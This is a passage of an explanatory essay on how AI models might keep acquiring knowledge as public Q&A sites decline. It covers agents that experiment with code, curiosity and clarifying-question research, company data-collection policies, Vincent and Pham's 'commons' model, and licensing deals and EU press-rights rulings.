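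An agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps, has a better chance. It can open the library's source code, notice the small counter, create a spreadsheet with 65,536 rows and run the program. If the library reports an empty file, the agent has learned something that no person wrote down. It learned this from running the program, much as a model in reinforcement learning finds out from a computer check whether its answer is right. Villalobos and colleagues briefly mention this possibility, and they expect that models will need to learn from interacting with the real world to surpass what people know about it.

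So models still need new knowledge, but people do not have to write all of it down. Many of the software questions on Stack Overflow were of a kind that an agent can now investigate for itself. This weakens Somers's argument most in software, the field of his main example.

An agent still cannot discover some of what programmers reported. A fault may appear only on a hospital's old scanner or when 50,000 customers log in at once, and an agent without access to those systems cannot reproduce it. Even with access, the agent has to decide what to test, because a library has far more possible combinations of inputs and settings than anyone could run. The library's users come across the combinations that matter by doing their work.

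Running code also doesn't always show whether its behavior is a fault. If the library skips blank rows, a run will reveal that, but somebody has to ask accountants whether they rely on those rows to separate months. Much of what people know outside software also has to be learned by asking them, such as how a medicine makes a patient feel or why a town's residents avoid a new bus route.

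## Models that ask people for what they do not know

A model can learn how a medicine makes patients feel only if somebody reports it. Somers's most speculative idea was that a model might notice when it lacks knowledge like this and ask people for it. Researchers have built parts of such a system, and AI companies already have other ways to get knowledge from people.

### Curiosity in machine learning

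In machine learning, a curious system chooses its actions or questions for what it can learn from them. Early designs rewarded a program for observations it had failed to predict. But a program watching random static on a television could never predict the next picture, so it could collect rewards forever. Later designs rewarded improvement in the program's predictions, so it got no reward for watching static, which never becomes easier to predict.

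*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) draws on this tradition to set a test of curiosity for agents that run on language models. A curious agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, chooses actions likely to improve those predictions, and corrects them from the results. It keeps the corrections after the task ends, in its connection weights or another store. An agent with open-ended curiosity decides for itself what to investigate. By this standard, an agent that finds a bug by running a program is curious only if it chose that test to learn from the result and can still use the finding in later tasks. The paper argues that current agents fall short because they try many things without updating a lasting picture of what they are investigating.

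A chatbot's clarifying question has a different purpose, which is to find out what the user wants. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The chatbot needs to ask which year the user means. The reply lets it choose between figures already in the table, and the model doesn't need to change.

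Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a small model to ask such questions. On a test about financial tables, it asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Part of the reward was

log P(right answer, given the user's reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

where P is the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the right answer. The method therefore needs someone to supply the right answer in advance. It can teach a model to find out what a user meant, but it can't directly reward a model for discovering something that its trainers don't know.

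People may not welcome many questions either. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions in four public collections of conversations, mostly with older models. Only 17% to 28% were what they call curiosity-oriented, such as "What else might explain this?", and even these were meant to help the user think. They also showed 50 people a direct answer, a routine question and a curious question as possible replies to the same message. Participants mostly preferred the direct answer, although the curious question was more likely to make them want to explore the subject. A model that asked questions for its own benefit would probably annoy people more.

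### Choosing questions in Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could choose informative questions in a version of the board game Battleship. A "captain" searches for ships hidden on an 8×8 board. On each turn, the captain can fire at a square or ask a yes-or-no question of a partner who sees the whole board. For comparison, the researchers first had 42 people play 126 games in pairs.

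The value of a question depends on how uncertain its answer is. If *p* is the probability of a yes, and the partner never makes a mistake, the expected gain in information is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A yes-or-no question gives one bit of information if both answers are equally likely, about 0.54 bits on average if the chance of a yes is one in eight, and none if the captain already knows the answer. The researchers had a model suggest several questions and turned each into a short program. They ran the programs on many possible boards that fitted what the captain knew, and picked the question expected to give the most information, allowing for occasional wrong answers.

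This raised the average information gained per question by up to 0.227 bits. It also nearly eliminated worthless questions, which had made up 18.5% of those asked by Llama-4-Scout, one of the weaker models. The researchers added similar methods for choosing where to fire and when to stop asking. With all three methods, Llama-4-Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people, and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5, a much stronger model, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost.

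The experiment shows that a fairly weak model can ask good questions if a program can generate the possible answers. Generating them is easy for a Battleship board but very hard for the causes of an obscure engine fault. The captain also knows whom to ask, and its partner can see the whole board. Somers's curious model would have to find the right engineer, who might be mistaken or unwilling to help. It would also have to keep the answer for later customers, while a captain can't use what it learns about one board in the next game.

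### What companies collect now

The closest existing tool to Somers's idea may be Anthropic Interviewer, which uses the company's model, Claude, to interview Claude users. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews with people in 159 countries, in 70 languages. One American freelancer said that Claude had helped them get a proper diagnosis after more than nine years of misdiagnosis. Anthropic's terms let it keep the answers for up to five years and use them to improve its models. For sessions since late March 2026, Anthropic may also publish answers without names, subject to participants' choices. But the interviews were about people's hopes and fears for AI, and were not designed to fill gaps Claude had found in its own knowledge.

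Ordinary conversations can provide training data without an interviewer. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. By default, OpenAI does not use content from its business services this way.

In 2025, Anthropic began asking people on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The change did not apply to its business services or to developers who build on its models. If a user agrees, Anthropic keeps the data for five years, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Users still had the choice under the July 2026 policy, though Anthropic may still use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safety team.

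Companies also buy knowledge from specialists. 姚 describes Snorkel AI, which used to sell tools for labeling data and now sells finished training sets. Its value tripled in a year to more than $3.5 billion. 姚 reports that Snorkel AI has experts set the standards for a dataset, then uses programs to apply them to many examples and adds some synthetic data. In a project with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patients' records and labeled 3,200 records to check the results. The model was 93% accurate at identifying a patient's HER2 type, which helps select patients for clinical trials. The experts' knowledge goes into a private dataset, unlike answers posted on a public site, which anyone could read.

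Personal agents could reach knowledge that people never type into a chat. OpenAI's Dots keep working between conversations. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that each Dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects. *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (TechSpot, 2026) presents Dots as rivals to Muse, Meta's personal agent. A builder's agent might see years of emails about which roof repairs lasted, and few builders would write that up for a public site.

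An agent can have access to those emails without its developer having permission to train on them. A dot can sign in to websites with its user's saved passwords if the user approves, but Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) lists the training setting separately from the settings for websites and passwords. By contrast, Claude can read a document in a user's Google Drive, but Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) excludes the raw content of connected services from training unless someone copies it into the conversation. The builder's agent could therefore use the emails to plan a repair without adding anything to the next model's training data.

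### More knowledge, less of it public

Vincent and Pham's post of February 2026 explains how models could keep improving while public sites decline. Vincent and Pham use four quantities:

- *E* is the energy people put into producing and contributing knowledge, including how good the results are.
- *D* is the data this work leaves behind.
- *M* is the quality of the models trained on that data.
- *C* is the "commons score", the percentage of the results that becomes public.

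People's effort produces data, the data improves models, and better models change how much people can do. *C* depends mainly on who keeps the records. If two companies offered identical models, but one put its users' transcripts in a public collection and the other kept them for its own training, *M* would be the same at both companies and *C* would be very different.

Vincent and Pham combine high and low values of *E* and *C* into four extreme outcomes:

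| | Little becomes public (low *C*) | Much becomes public (high *C*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Low effort (low *E*)** | Skills waste away, and companies depend on small groups of paid data workers | People lose skills, but the commons struggles on |
| **High effort (high *E*)** | People can do more, but companies control the data | People can do more, and the results build up as public goods |

They think the world is moving toward high effort and low publication. Suppose programmers used to work out 1,000 fixes a month and publish 600 of them. With coding agents, they work out 5,000 but publish only 200. The commons gets a third as many fixes, while the number that stay private rises from 400 to 4,800. If enough users allow training on their sessions, the models improve even as programmers publish less.

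More can become public even when *C* falls. If the same programmers published 20% of their 5,000 fixes a month, 1,000 would become public, more than before. The number of questions on Stack Overflow has fallen steeply, but Vincent and Pham have no comparable measure of total effort. They infer from the number of products people are making with AI tools that total effort may be rising. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak.

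They call the result a quasi-enclosure, a term borrowed from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. Enclosure originally meant fencing off common land. The old Stack Overflow archive is still open, but people's conversations with coding agents are held on servers closed to the public. The enclosure is only "quasi" because companies still offer the benefits widely, often at a low price or free, although they could stop.

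For many programmers, this is a better arrangement. Stack Overflow's users had to describe a problem to strangers, wait for a reply and risk having the question closed. A coding agent can read the program, try a fix and test it. Most visitors to Stack Overflow never wrote anything, but Vincent and Pham argue that almost everyone who uses a coding agent creates valuable data. One user's correction may improve the next model for millions of others. If the purpose of a knowledge commons is to help people, the number of public posts is a poor measure of its success.

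The old system was also less open than it can seem. *Community is the future of AI*, a 2023 post by Stack Overflow's chief executive, said that more than 15,000 organizations used the company's private product to store internal knowledge. It also warned that knowledge could end up inside models that people must pay to use. Stack Overflow had a commercial interest in that warning, but Vincent and Pham share the concern, even though they accept much of the case for coding agents.

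They reply that users have no guarantee the arrangement will last. A company could raise its prices, withdraw a model or change who can use it. In their example, the company ends a $200-a-month plan for individuals and sells only $100,000-a-month packages to managers who want to replace their workers. Competition makes this less likely, since customers could move to another company. But nobody outside an AI company could put the conversations on its servers back online, whereas anyone with a copy of Stack Overflow's archive could legally do so if that site closed.

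This argument is about risk and doesn't show that most users are worse off now. It is strongest when only one company holds the knowledge, because a competitor cannot easily replace that knowledge.

### Links, licenses and payments

Somers wanted AI companies to credit their sources and keep people writing. Links in AI answers credit the sources and send some visits back to them. But Vincent and Pham cite Pew Research Center findings that people clicked through to other sites less often when Google showed an AI summary. Links bring a site money only indirectly, through advertising or donations, and bring new contributors only if some visitors stay to write.

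Stack Overflow made a more direct arrangement with OpenAI in May 2024. It agreed to supply its posts for use in OpenAI's products, and OpenAI agreed to credit the site in ChatGPT, which may bring it some visits. The companies did not publish the price, and any payment goes to Stack Overflow, not to the programmers who wrote the answers. The agreement does not appear to have brought contributors back, since the number of questions kept falling steeply afterward.

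Such payments could be worth little to individuals. Courtney Radsch reported in Washington Monthly that OpenAI and Google had each made a $60 million deal with Reddit, and that Reddit's users would get nothing. If Reddit had split one of those payments equally among its 73 million daily users, each would have received about 82 cents. Large publishers can do better. News Corp's deal with OpenAI was worth $250 million, compared with an estimated $1 million to $5 million for several others, and Radsch expects such deals to speed the decline of smaller publishers.

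Wikimedia Enterprise gives technology companies a structured way to pay for their use of Wikipedia. The money can support the site without volunteers being paid for individual edits. These payments do not in themselves send readers to Wikipedia or recruit editors, though they could fund tools that make editing easier.

European law may soon force some AI companies to pay news publishers. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, which retrieves news articles from the web to answer questions. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General, gave the EU's Court of Justice his opinion on the case. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Google could infringe publishers' rights if an answer lets readers skip the article, or if Gemini gets past a paywall to retrieve it. Facts remain free to use. The opinion does not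 bind the judges, who had not yet ruled when EconoTimes reported it in *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026).

In *Setback for Google*, Kitson (2026) points out that a ruling like this could bring publishers money, because Google might have to pay fees. It could also bring them visits if Google made its answers less complete. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) doubts that publishers have the power to bargain for good terms, and notes that no competition authority has found that they do.

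*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) offers much less to volunteer sites. It concerns a right of press publishers, and it would not stop a chatbot from repeating the facts in a programmer's answer. It also gives Like Company no payment for training, as Szpunar considered the questions about training inadmissible because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the company's articles. Fees could pay journalists to report new facts, but they would not give programmers a reason to answer questions in public.

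Vincent and Pham also suggest putting more data into the commons, through laws, company policies or users who choose to share their own. For example, a coding agent that has fixed a bug could draft a public explanation and ask its user for permission to post it. This would add new knowledge without first having to persuade somebody to write by offering payment or a link. But the draft might reveal an employer's code, and somebody would have to check that the explanation was right. Volunteers might not want to do the checking, since Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike in 2023 over the handling of AI-generated posts.
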